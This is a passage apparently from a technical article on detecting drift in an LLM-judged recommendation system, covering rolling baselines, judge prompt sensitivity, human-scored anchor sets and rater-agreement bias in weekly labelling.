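A sudden 2-point rise in the rating also triggers an alert, because a data problem is more likely than a real improvement of that size.

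The second check finds some declines that the first would miss, but both baselines move. On average, the data in the 7-day window are 3.5 days old and those in the 30-day window are 15 days old, so the second check measures only 11.5 days of decline. In one run, 28% of recommendations were alerts. If that share rose by 0.8 points a day, almost every recommendation would be an alert after three months, yet the second check would never measure a rise of more than 9.2 points. Staff would probably notice, because the monitor also reports individual bad recommendations. A third baseline, fixed at a time when people had checked the recommendations, would give a warning within about two weeks.

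Nesen and colleagues used their judgement to set limits that balanced sensitivity against the number of alerts, and have not measured the detection delay or false-alarm rate. In their results, experts rated the alerts and agreed that 98 of 116 deserved action. The monitor also exposed two faults, one of which had filled gaps in a list of children's products with items such as an adult horror novel. In a test on 99 products, a new set of algorithms reduced the share of alerts from 41.6% to 9.8%. Finding these two faults does not show that the monitor can detect a slow decline.

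The judge can drift too, for example if its supplier updates it. Nesen and colleagues found that o3 caught 63% of bad substitute products with one prompt but only 32% after the prompt was rewritten. Across all types of recommendation, the share of alerts fell only from 24.1% to 20.3%. An unannounced change in the judge could have the same effect, and the fall in alerts would look like better recommendations.

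*Who Drifted* (2026) proposes separating the two kinds of drift with anchors, a fixed set of items that people have already scored. The current judge regularly rescores them. Because neither the items nor the human scores change, a lasting shift in the judge's scores must come from the judge.

| Live scores | Anchor scores | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Fall | Unchanged | The system or its inputs have changed |
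| Fall | Fall | The judge has become stricter, and the system may have changed too |
| Unchanged | Rise | The judge has become more lenient and is hiding a decline |

Nesen and colleagues also intend their checks to complement occasional re-scoring of a fixed set. But a fixed set of old items can't show whether the judge handles new products well. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a team that has people label about 300 fresh items each week, with extra weight on new products. At least three people label the items, and the team compares the judge's agreement with the majority label to each person's. This comparison slightly favors the people, because each person's own vote helps decide the majority. If three people chose at random between two labels, each would agree with the majority 75% of the time, while a judge choosing at random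 would agree only 50% of the time. The team could correct for this by comparing each person with the other raters only.
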